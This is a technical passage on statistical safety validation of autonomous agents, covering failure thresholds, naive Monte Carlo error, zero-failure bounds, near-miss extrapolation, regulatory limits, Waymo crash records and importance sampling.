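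The correction can't account for a failure region that none of the simulator runs has reached. Renganathan and Booth therefore draw a slowly shrinking share of their tests from $P_0$, which guarantees that the method eventually explores everywhere. On a test function with two parameters and four separate failure regions, the five starting runs missed three, and the method had found all four after 45 runs. But if a region has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the surrogate's predictions don't point to it, finding it takes about a million draws from $P_0$, just as it would without a surrogate. Their experiments had between two and five parameters, and a surrogate can miss far more in a space with 426 parameters.

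## The threshold that defines an adverse event

The threshold $\gamma$ turns each run's safety score into either a failure or a non-failure, which is necessary for defining a failure probability. Some thresholds follow from the physical situation, such as the edge of a landing pad, but others are a matter of judgement. In the OpenPilot test, a run with a minimum time to collision of 0.09 seconds counted as a failure and a run with 0.11 seconds didn't, although a passenger could hardly have told the two apart.

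A tester can also calculate the failure probability for every threshold, which gives a curve, $p(\gamma)$. The curve never falls as $\gamma$ increases, because a run that scores below one threshold also scores below every higher one. Naive Monte Carlo needs no extra runs to estimate the curve, since the tester can use the same scores to report the share of runs below each $\gamma$.

Norden and colleagues' curve for OpenPilot drops steeply near 1 second. Crashes score exactly zero, and the formula counts only scores below $\gamma$, so setting $\gamma$ to 0 excludes them. To separate crashes from near misses and get the crash probability, the tester has to count the runs that score zero.

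### Two racing agents with nearly equal averages

Sinha and colleagues used such curves to compare two neural-network agents, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer, on the racing game with randomly generated tracks. Their average rewards were 903 and 899, with standard deviations of 49 and 46. By convention, an agent has solved the game if it averages 900 over 100 runs. The standard error of such an average is nearly 5 points, so either agent could pass or fail by chance.

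They then estimated how often each agent scores below 150, which is a collapse for an agent that normally gets about 900. The probabilities were about $2.5\times10^{-5}$ for AttentionAgentRacer and $9.5\times10^{-6}$ for WorldModelRacer, so AttentionAgentRacer fails about 2.6 times as often despite its slightly higher average score. These reference values come from 2 million ordinary runs of each agent, in which AttentionAgentRacer failed about 50 times and WorldModelRacer about 19. With counts this small, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.6 to 4.5, but WorldModelRacer is very probably safer at this threshold.

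Nobody could have worked this out from the averages and standard deviations. A reward of 150 is about 15 standard deviations below AttentionAgentRacer's average, and a normal distribution would put the probability of a reward that low near $10^{-53}$. The failures happen on unusual tracks, mostly ones where the radius and angle change sharply between consecutive checkpoints. When Sinha and colleagues raised the threshold to 225 to collect more failures for study, AttentionAgentRacer's failures fell into two distinct groups, while WorldModelRacer's formed one.

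The ranking of two agents can also depend on $\gamma$. Suppose agent A scores below 600 in one run in 1,000 and below 150 in one run in 100,000, while agent B scores below 600 in one run in 5,000 and below 150 in one run in 20,000. A has more mediocre races but B has more disasters, so someone who publishes the failure probability at only one threshold can make either agent look safer.

### Two rockets and a landing pad

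A rocket that lands vertically needs spare thrust to correct for wind, but stronger thrusters reduce the payload it can carry. Sinha and colleagues compared two designs whose correcting thrusters can supply 15 percent (Rocket1) and 10 percent (Rocket2) of the main engine's thrust. Each run simulated 20 seconds of flight, with 100 random numbers describing the gusts. The safety score was the negative of the distance from the centre of the pad at touchdown, so higher is safer. For a pad of radius 15 metres, the threshold $\gamma$ is $-15$.

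The requirement was at most $10^{-5}$ failures per landing. Rocket1 failed with probability $2.3\times10^{-5}$ and Rocket2 with probability $2.4\times10^{-4}$, so neither met it. These reference values come from 50 million runs, which produced more than 1,000 failures even for Rocket1, so sampling error can't explain the excess.

In this case the threshold is the radius of the pad, which engineers can change. Each point on the curve corresponds to a different radius, so they can look for the radius above 15 metres at which Rocket1's failure probability drops to $10^{-5}$. They could also design a third rocket that has more thrust but carries less payload. A slightly larger pad doesn't look promising for Rocket2, which is too far from the requirement, but its failures are more alike than Rocket1's, which might make them easier to fix.

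The event doesn't cover everything that makes a landing safe. The score depends only on where the rocket touches down, so a rocket that hit the centre of the pad at 50 metres a second would get a perfect score. The simulation also leaves out the risk of tipping over, because it treats the rocket as a single point with mass.

### From a probability per run to a rate

The rocket's failure probability is per landing, which is a natural unit. A ten-second stretch of motorway is not, so testers usually convert a driving result into a rate. If each run lasts $T$ seconds at an average speed $v$, then $1/p$ runs cover

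$$\frac{1}{p}\,vT$$

metres for each expected failure. For OpenPilot's ten-second runs at 20 metres a second, this gives the familiar 1,250 miles. In time, it is one failure in about 28 hours.

This assumes that danger is spread evenly within a run and that the runs represent the miles in question. Every OpenPilot run had five other vehicles close to the car. If only a quarter of a driver's motorway miles are that busy and the rest are practically free of danger, the rate for that driver is one failure per 5,000 miles. The figure can't be used to estimate a rate for city streets, because the base distribution doesn't include them.

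A rate still understates what happens when many people use an agent. If one use fails with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent uses all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-np},$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. Take $p = 10^{-6}$ and a million uses. The expected number of failures is $np = 1$, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63 percent. There is a 37 percent chance of no failures and a 26 percent chance of two or more. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1 percent, $p$ has to be about $10^{-8}$.

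The expected number of failures is 1 whether or not the uses are independent, but the 63 percent chance of at least one failure depends on independence. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 times a day for 1,000 days and fails only in a kind of storm that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each day. During the storm, each use fails with probability 1/1,000. The average $p$ is still $10^{-6}$ and the expected number of failures is still 1, but the chance of at least one falls to 47 percent because failures are more likely to come several at a time.

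### What near misses say about crashes

Raising $\gamma$ gives the tester more events to count, and it is tempting to treat a count of near misses as a measure of the risk of a crash. The two are related by

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{near miss})\times\mathbb{P}(\text{crash}\mid\text{near miss}),$$

if every crash also counts as a near miss. Comparing two agents by their near misses works only if the last factor is about the same for both. Suppose an agent has a near miss in one run in 1,000, and one near miss in 100 becomes a crash. An update halves the near misses, but now one in 25 becomes a crash. The record looks twice as good, and crashes have doubled.

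Road-safety researchers have argued for years about whether near misses and crashes differ in kind. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, cites two tests that earlier researchers proposed for using near misses to study driver distraction. Near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that near-miss measures can rank dangers but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk, because many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely and the correlation with crashes changes with the context and the threshold.

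Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers a way to estimate the last factor without observing a crash. Let $\gamma_0$ be a near-miss threshold and $\gamma_1$ a lower score that marks the catastrophe. If $\gamma_0$ is far enough into the tail, then for most ordinary distributions

$$p(\gamma_1) \approx p(\gamma_0)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma_1}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

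The tester estimates $\sigma$ and $\xi$ from how far the near misses fall below $\gamma_0$. The scale $\sigma$ describes how quickly worse scores become rarer. The shape $\xi$ describes how the tail continues: it ends at a finite point if $\xi$ is negative, falls exponentially if $\xi$ is zero, and falls more slowly if $\xi$ is positive. (Forecasts of rare failures in language models can use a similar extrapolation.)

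Suppose one run in 100 has a time to collision below 1 second, a crash corresponds to 0, and $\sigma$ is 0.2 seconds.

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|
| $-0.2$ | 0 |
| $-0.1$ | $9.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| 0 | $6.7\times10^{-5}$ |
| 0.1 | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the data would barely distinguish neighbouring rows. Errors in $\sigma$ partly offset errors in $\xi$. By the usual large-sample formula, with $\xi$ near zero, the extrapolation in this example needs a little over half as many runs as counting crashes would for the same precision. The difference grows with the distance between the near-miss threshold and the crash. If the crash were 10 times $\sigma$ below the threshold instead of 5, the extrapolation would need about a thirteenth as many runs as counting crashes.

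*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) sets out the formal conditions. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, and as the sample grows, the distribution of its worst value, suitably rescaled, must approach one of the standard extreme-value forms. Independent simulated runs from a fixed $P_0$ meet the first condition, but road data may not, because near misses cluster in rush hours and bad weather. The formula also describes a limit, so a good fit to the near misses doesn't prove that the same curve continues to a crash. OpenPilot's curve bends near 1 second, so an extrapolation from milder events could have been badly wrong.

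The method has had some success on real roads. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied it to a 250,000-kilometre field test in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, and got a rate of rear-end collisions that was reasonable compared with crash statistics. Rear-end collisions are a favourable case, though, because a car that nearly hits the one in front has often made the same mistake as a car that does hit it. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, Åsljung and Fredriksson found that the choice of threat measure strongly affects the conclusions.

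Later work has not settled that choice. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a systematic way to pick the near-miss threshold and tests it on field data from Volvo cars, using a measure of how hard a car would have to brake. But *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, finds no single measure that is valid for every type of conflict. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) calls the approach very promising because it needs much less driving than conventional tests. It also reports finding no published criteria for selecting the measure, and names the validity of the mathematical assumptions as the one significant threat.

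The most serious objection to extrapolating from near misses is that the worst outcomes may have a different cause. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) explicitly assumes the opposite, that conflicts and collisions are both extremes of ordinary interactions, at different levels of intensity. Suppose an agent has two faults. It brakes slightly late in one run in 100, which causes near misses, and the late braking alone leads to a crash with probability $4.5\times10^{-7}$ per run. In one run in 100,000 it doesn't see a lorry and drives into it at full speed. The true crash probability is about $1.05\times10^{-5}$. A tester with 10,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of never seeing the second fault. The 100 or so near misses would fit the theory, but the crash probability extrapolated from them would be about 23 times too low.

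The measure can also leave out a cause. According to *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), most studies of this kind count only near misses between vehicles and ignore those with kerbs and barriers. Such a study provides little evidence about cars that leave the road on their own, however many near misses it collects.

In a simulator, testers can check the assumption by using a rare-event method to generate some severe failures directly and comparing their causes with those of the near misses. If most near misses come from cars cutting in sharply but most crashes come from sun glare on the camera, the extrapolation has no basis. On real roads, this check would require observing crashes, which the extrapolation is meant to make unnecessary.

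### Failure probability and expected harm

A failure probability counts every run below the threshold equally. OpenPilot's glancing collisions and its violent ones each added the same amount to $p$. If $H$ is the harm done in a run, and runs that don't fail do no harm, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = p\;\mathbb{E}[H \mid \text{failure}].$$

An agent that fails twice as often but does a tenth of the harm each time has a fifth of the expected harm.

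When the score measures severity, the curve already contains this information. Let $D$ be the rocket's distance from the centre of the pad at touchdown. The expected distance beyond the edge, counting landings on the pad as zero, is the area under the curve past 15 metres:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(D-15,\,0)\big] = \int_{15}^{\infty} \mathbb{P}(D > r)\,dr.$$

Two rockets can have the same $p$ at 15 metres even if one always misses the pad by 1 metre and the other by 45. The area for the second is 45 times as large. This calculation doesn't work for time to collision, because all crashes score zero. The tester would have to record something else, such as the speed at impact.

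Measured in deaths, expected harm is also the same for a one-in-1,000 chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths, but a regulator may well want to treat them differently. It could do so by setting a separate limit for each level of severity.

### Official limits and their units

Aviation regulators take this approach. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for large aircraft, relates the permitted average probability of each failure condition per flight hour to the condition's severity, from minor to catastrophic. Manufacturers may show compliance with the underlying regulation in other ways. Under the European standard for large aeroplanes, the limit for a catastrophic failure condition is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, according to the training company Sassofia (2024).

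The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where that number comes from. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute $10^{-9}$ per hour. "One in a billion" is therefore the limit for a single failure condition, and an aircraft that just meets it for all 100 has a total risk 100 times as high.

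Averaging over flight hours also affects the result. If a fault can cause harm only during landing, with probability $10^{-8}$ per landing, the average is $10^{-9}$ per hour on ten-hour flights and $10^{-8}$ on one-hour flights. The same equipment therefore meets the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour on the longer flights but exceeds it by a factor of ten on the shorter ones.

Aviation rules combine probabilities with other requirements. Designers have to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The FAA also exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirement and asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because evacuations happen in too many ways for anyone to determine the probabilities.

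A footnote in the European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation from all causes combined. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. They must also show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 without changing the footnote. It added a requirement that automated valet parking systems avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in the car's path, without setting an acceptable frequency.

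Industry standards also use distance. Betschinske and colleagues describe an example from ISO 21448, an international standard for vehicle safety, in which an automatic braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between instances of needless braking must therefore be at least the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of those collisions.

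These limits are not directly comparable. The aviation limit of $10^{-9}$ applies to the probability of one failure condition, while the European driving limit of $10^{-7}$ counts people killed, so a crash with two deaths counts twice. The estimate for OpenPilot, one failure in 10,000 runs, equals 0.036 failures per hour, or 360,000 times the driving limit. But OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that the European rule doesn't cover, the simulation had no supervising driver, and the failures include near misses. Comparing the two figures requires the expected number of deaths per failure. If there were one death per 1,000 failures, the unsupervised software would still exceed the limit by a factor of 360.

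### Choosing the threshold before seeing the results

A tester who chooses $\gamma$ after looking at the scores can make any agent pass. If the lowest score in 10,000 runs is 0.13 seconds, a threshold of 0.12 gives no failures, and the standard 95 percent upper confidence bound on $p$ is then about $3\times10^{-4}$. Another agent's lowest score might be 0.03 seconds, and a threshold of 0.02 would give the same bound. The bound is valid only if the tester would have used that threshold whatever the scores were.

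Comparisons have the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose two agents have identical curves, and a tester looks for a difference at ten thresholds, chosen so that the two agents together have 10, 20, and so on up to 100 failures. If the test used at each threshold wrongly reports a difference at most about 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten tests reports a difference is between 15 and 20 percent. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar mistake, called optional stopping, in which a tester extends a trial that has not yet met its target. Each extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. Raising the threshold step by step adds failures to the count much as extending the trial does.

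To fix $\gamma$ in advance, the tester ties it to a consequence, such as the radius of the pad, contact between two vehicles, or the point where braking can no longer prevent a crash. The tester can still publish the whole curve with the chosen threshold marked, so that readers can see whether a slightly different threshold would have changed the conclusion. The confidence intervals usually drawn around such a curve are each valid only for a single threshold chosen beforehand. If the results show that $\gamma$ was poorly chosen, the tester can pick a better threshold, report both, and estimate the probability at the new one from fresh runs.

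## Why rare failures cannot simply be counted

Once a tester has fixed the base distribution $P_0$, the score and the threshold, the obvious way to estimate $p$ is naive Monte Carlo, which means drawing tests from $P_0$, running them and reporting the fraction that fail. This works well when the agent fails often, but a good agent finishes nearly every run safely, and a safe run gives very little information about how often failures occur.

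### The error of a count

Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th of $N$ independent runs fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of the $Z_i$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat p] = p, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

The variance of a single $Z_i$ is $p - p^2$, because $Z_i^2 = Z_i$, and averaging $N$ independent copies divides it by $N$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

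$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees, and the expected number is $Np$. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures. If $p = 10^{-5}$, that means ten million runs, which at ten seconds each take a little over three years of simulated time. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*: estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs.

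In highway tests by O'Kelly and colleagues, 100,000 ordinary runs of one agent gave an estimated failure probability of $2.0\times10^{-5}$ at the strictest threshold, which corresponds to two failures. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for two failures runs from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to $7.2\times10^{-5}$, a factor of 30. They then did 1.3 million runs, which produced about 16 failures and an estimate of $1.2\times10^{-5}$, but the standard error was still 25 percent of the estimate.

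### Why the error has to be relative

These estimates should be judged by their relative error, because it matters whether a million uses of the agent will bring ten failures or a hundred. A small absolute error doesn't show that the test was good. With 10,000 runs and $p = 10^{-5}$, the standard error is about 0.00003, but a tester who runs nothing and reports $p = 0$ is off by only 0.00001.

Those 10,000 runs can't give an accurate estimate even by luck, because no failure count produces a value between zero and $10^{-4}$. About 90 percent of the time the runs contain no failures, and the estimate is zero. About 9 percent of the time they contain one, and the estimate is $10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high.

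As an agent's failure probability $p$ falls, the absolute error from a fixed number of runs shrinks like $\sqrt{p}$, but the relative error grows like $1/\sqrt{p}$. An agent that fails a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many runs for the same relative error.

Sinha and colleagues tested naive Monte Carlo, which counts failures, on two rockets. They gave it the same budget as the other methods, between 50,000 and 100,000 runs, and repeated each estimate ten times. The typical error was 29 percent for Rocket2, which fails about 24 times in 100,000 landings, and 105 percent for Rocket1, which fails about a tenth as often. The estimates were accurate enough to show that Rocket2 missed the required failure rate of $10^{-5}$, but not to show whether Rocket1 met it.

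Severe events have the same problem. In the earlier example with a standard normal $X$, if an agent fails when $X$ exceeds 4, estimating its failure probability with a 10 percent error takes about 3 million runs. Raising the threshold to 5 increases this to about 350 million runs, and raising it to 6 increases it to about 100 billion. Norden and colleagues note that for any score with a light tail, the required number of runs grows exponentially as the threshold becomes stricter.

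### What a clean record proves

Often the tester sees no failures. The estimate and its calculated standard error are then both zero. That standard error is wrong because $p$ is still uncertain, but the runs do rule out large values of $p$. As with the earlier bound for clean pairs of real and simulated tests, setting the chance of $N$ runs without a failure, $(1-p)^N$, equal to 0.05 gives a 95 percent upper bound on $p$ of about $-\ln(0.05)/N$, or $3/N$.

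If $p$ were above this bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. The probability that $p$ is below the bound also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent. A single failure raises the bound to $4.7/N$, and two raise it to $6.3/N$.

Showing that $p$ is below $10^{-5}$ therefore takes 300,000 runs without a failure, far fewer than the ten million needed to measure a $p$ of that size. But an agent is likely to pass this test only if its true $p$ is well below the limit. If its $p$ is $5\times10^{-6}$, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance, it would need a $p$ of about $3.5\times10^{-7}$, about 28 times below the limit.

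### A truck planner with no collisions in 2,000 runs

Warner and colleagues faced this situation when they tested the self-driving truck's planning software in their cut-in scenario, with the sensor noise at its permitted limit. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary runs, which took 26 hours. A simple textbook driver model had collided in 40.1 percent of its runs.

The comparison with the textbook model is decisive, but the 2,000 clean runs show only that the truck's own $p$ is below $3/2000$, or 0.15 percent, for this scenario and this noise. That is about one collision in 670 cut-ins. Warner and colleagues attribute the absence of collisions to the planner's "already high reliability". They may be right, but one collision per 1,000 cut-ins would be a terrible record for a truck, and the test would still have come out clean 14 percent of the time at that rate.

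Ten million runs of the simulator would take 15 years on one machine and cost about $157,000 at the quoted cloud price. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. A trucking company could afford that once, but hardly for every scenario and every software release.

Warner and colleagues then tried two methods that search for collisions. In adaptive stress testing, a second program learns by trial and error which noise to inject. It receives a penalty for improbable noise and a larger one if the run ends without a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, draws new sequences from the model, and repeats the process. In 300 runs of each method after training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6 percent and diffusion-based failure sampling in 3.1 percent.

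Each percentage is the share of runs that ended in a collision under noise chosen by the search method, whereas the planner's failure probability $p$ is the share under $P_0$. If $p$ were 3.1 percent, the 2,000 ordinary runs should have included about 62 collisions, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in $10^{27}$. The percentages also depend heavily on the search settings. When Warner and colleagues changed only the learning rate of adaptive stress testing and kept the truck's software the same, the collision rate fell from 96 to 3 percent.

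A tester estimating $p$ from runs like these would have to weight each run by the ratio of its probability under $P_0$ to its probability in the search. Warner and colleagues report how probable the noise was, and it was far more plausible in the collisions from diffusion-based sampling than in those from adaptive stress testing. But the density of individual failures doesn't determine $p$, which also depends on how many other sequences fail.

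The searches are still useful to the engineers because they show that the planner can collide under noise that the specification allows. Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling. They classed four as physically unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough, and blamed the other five on the planner. Each collision cost about 52 cents of computing, while 2,000 ordinary runs cost over $31 and produced none.

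### Counting on real roads

Driving on real roads removes the simulator error, and $P_0$ comes from the road itself, but the arithmetic of rare events stays the same. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 rates for American drivers to calculate how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher | Miles to measure that rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
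|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles is the zero-failure bound, which is 3 divided by the death rate per mile. Measuring a rate within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes 96 events. The last column is based on an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

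Google's project became the robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The counts in this table are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The last column applies the $1/\sqrt{Np}$ rule to Waymo's own count.

| Crashes involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Relative error of Waymo's rate |
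|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 7% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 11% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 58% |

Three crashes are too few to measure a rate. The 95 percent interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, a factor of 14. Even 8.8 is far below 58, so the data show a reduction but not its exact size. The record became informative sooner than the 2016 table might suggest because Kalra and Paddock's last column is for an improvement of 20 percent, and an improvement of 80 percent takes far fewer miles to detect. Waymo reported a statistically significant result in Atlanta after only 5.4 million miles.

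Finer questions remain open, such as whether Waymo's cars have fewer serious head-on crashes than human drivers. They were in nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected for human drivers, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

Deaths are the most important open question. Waymo doesn't report them separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, puts the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 3.3 deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, only a record with no deaths could show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence. The comparison is rough, because the national figure includes motorways and country roads that Waymo's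 benchmarks leave out. It also counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes.

Confidence intervals for crash rates cover only the randomness of the counts, not errors in the human benchmark, which depends on how many crashes people fail to report. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, but gives no confidence interval for that correction.

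An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The result for Austin was 4 percent higher than for humans, but the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for any other company, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage.

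There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have. Given the fall in serious injuries, they have probably caused fewer deaths too, but the death count is not yet enough to confirm this.

### Whether the evidence survives a software update

The 271.3 million miles belong to many versions of the software. If version $v$ drove $m_v$ miles and has a crash rate of $\lambda_v$, the pooled record estimates the average

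$$\bar\lambda = \frac{\sum_v m_v \lambda_v}{\sum_v m_v},$$

and the version that goes out tomorrow isn't in it. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, objects that arguments from mileage assume that updates never create a new defect, which is not how software works. (Koopman was writing when Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, and estimated that the company would need perhaps 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. The fleet has since grown enough to make that estimate obsolete, but the objection still stands.)

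Waymo acknowledges that most of its analysis pools all releases, and says that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. It would, which is why the safety of a single release is hard to establish. If miles driven by earlier versions don't count, a new version needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that its rate is below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the whole fleet could do this in weeks. For deaths, the same calculation gives 250 million miles, nearly the company's entire record.

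Detecting that an update has made the software worse is even harder. Suppose it doubles the rate of injury crashes, from 0.67 to 1.35 per million miles. Even if the old rate were known exactly, it would take about 14 million miles of driving to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a doubling of the serious-injury crash rate from its present low level would take more than 800 million miles.

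For this reason, a company has to judge each release before that release has any road miles. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate version against acceptance criteria and later uses the road record to check that this process works. The pooled record supports the process, since a series of dangerous releases would have shown up in it. But in this test of the process, each release is only one trial. If a company has made 30 comparable updates and none was dangerous, the zero-failure bound on the chance that the next one is dangerous is just under 10 percent.

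In simulation, the tester can run the old and the new version on the same settings. Then

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + P_0(\text{the new version fails and the old one doesn't}).$$

The old evidence still applies to the first term. The second needs new runs, and to show that it is below $10^{-5}$, the tester needs 300,000 settings without a new failure. An engineer who can prove that an update leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in most situations can concentrate testing on the rest. That may work for a changed braking rule, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation.

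Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo discuss several possible reporting windows, including one that covers only a specific version's road record. They recommend choosing the window before looking at the data, for the same reason a tester should fix the threshold in advance.

### Where plain counting works better

Rare-event methods use some of their runs to learn where the failures are, and those runs are wasted when failures are common. In the OpenPilot test, Norden and colleagues found that naive Monte Carlo was more efficient than multilevel splitting for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Sinha and colleagues found the same crossover in their synthetic problem with two parameters. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a naive Monte Carlo estimate with a 10 percent relative error takes 100,000 runs, or about 12 days of simulated time at ten seconds each. A hundred machines running in real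 time would finish in under three hours.

Rare-event methods don't always beat naive Monte Carlo, even when failures are very rare. On Mountain Car, where the failing region is very irregular and the failure probability was $1.6\times10^{-5}$, Sinha and colleagues found that naive Monte Carlo beat two of the three rare-event methods they tried. Its mean-square relative error was 0.24, compared with 0.54 for multilevel splitting and 0.39 for a simpler version of their own method.

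The error of plain counting also doesn't depend on the shape of the failing region or on how well the score ranks the safe runs. Counting needs no tuning, and a tester can calculate in advance how many runs it will take. Norden, Sinha and their colleagues checked their faster methods against reference values they got by counting failures in between 160,000 and 50 million runs.

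## Importance sampling: testing where failures are common and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the tester draws tests from a proposal, a distribution under which the agent fails more often than under $P_0$, and weights each failure to correct for the difference. If the proposal makes heavy rain ten times as common, each failure in heavy rain counts as a tenth of a failure. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that the method can turn an intractable problem into an easy one, but can also give infinite variance.

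### The weighted estimate

Let $q$ be the density of the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral for $p$ gives

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{f(x)<\gamma\}\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)<\gamma\}\,w(X)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The ratio $w(x)$ is the importance weight. The tester draws $X_1,\dots,X_N$ from $q$, runs the agent on each, and reports

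$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)<\gamma\}\,w(X_i).$$

This estimate is right on average if $q(x)$ is positive at every failing setting that $P_0$ can produce. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) states this support condition for accident rates. The proposal can leave out safe settings, since they add nothing to the sum. But if it leaves out fog when fog accounts for 30 percent of the failure probability, the estimate converges to 70 percent of $p$, and more runs won't correct it.

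The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\int_{f(x)<\gamma}\frac{p_0(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - p^2\right).$$

A good proposal therefore needs to be large where failures are likely under $P_0$, and it must not be tiny at any failing setting. The ideal choice is $P_0$ restricted to the failures and rescaled:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{f(x)<\gamma\}\,p_0(x)}{p}.$$

Every draw from $q^*$ is a failure with weight $p_0(x)/q^*(x) = p$. The average weight is therefore exactly $p$, with zero variance, and Renganathan and Booth point out that a single run is enough.

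The tester cannot use this proposal, because its formula contains $p$ and the set of failing settings, both of which the tester is trying to find. Running naive Monte Carlo and keeping only the failures does give draws from $q^*$, but each draw takes $1/p$ runs on average, and its weight is still unknown. The practical methods all search for a distribution that resembles $q^*$ and has a density that a computer can evaluate.

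### One failure region

Take the standard normal $X$ again, with failure above 4 and $p = 3.2\times10^{-5}$. If the proposal is a normal distribution centred at 4 with standard deviation 1, about half the runs fail, and the weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}.$$

A failure at 4 counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and one at 5 counts as 0.000006. The relative variance per run is the variance of one run's contribution divided by $p^2$. Dividing that by $N$ gives the squared relative error of the estimate.

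| Centre of the proposal | Runs that fail | Relative variance per run | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 31,600 | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 50% | 4.5 | 450 |
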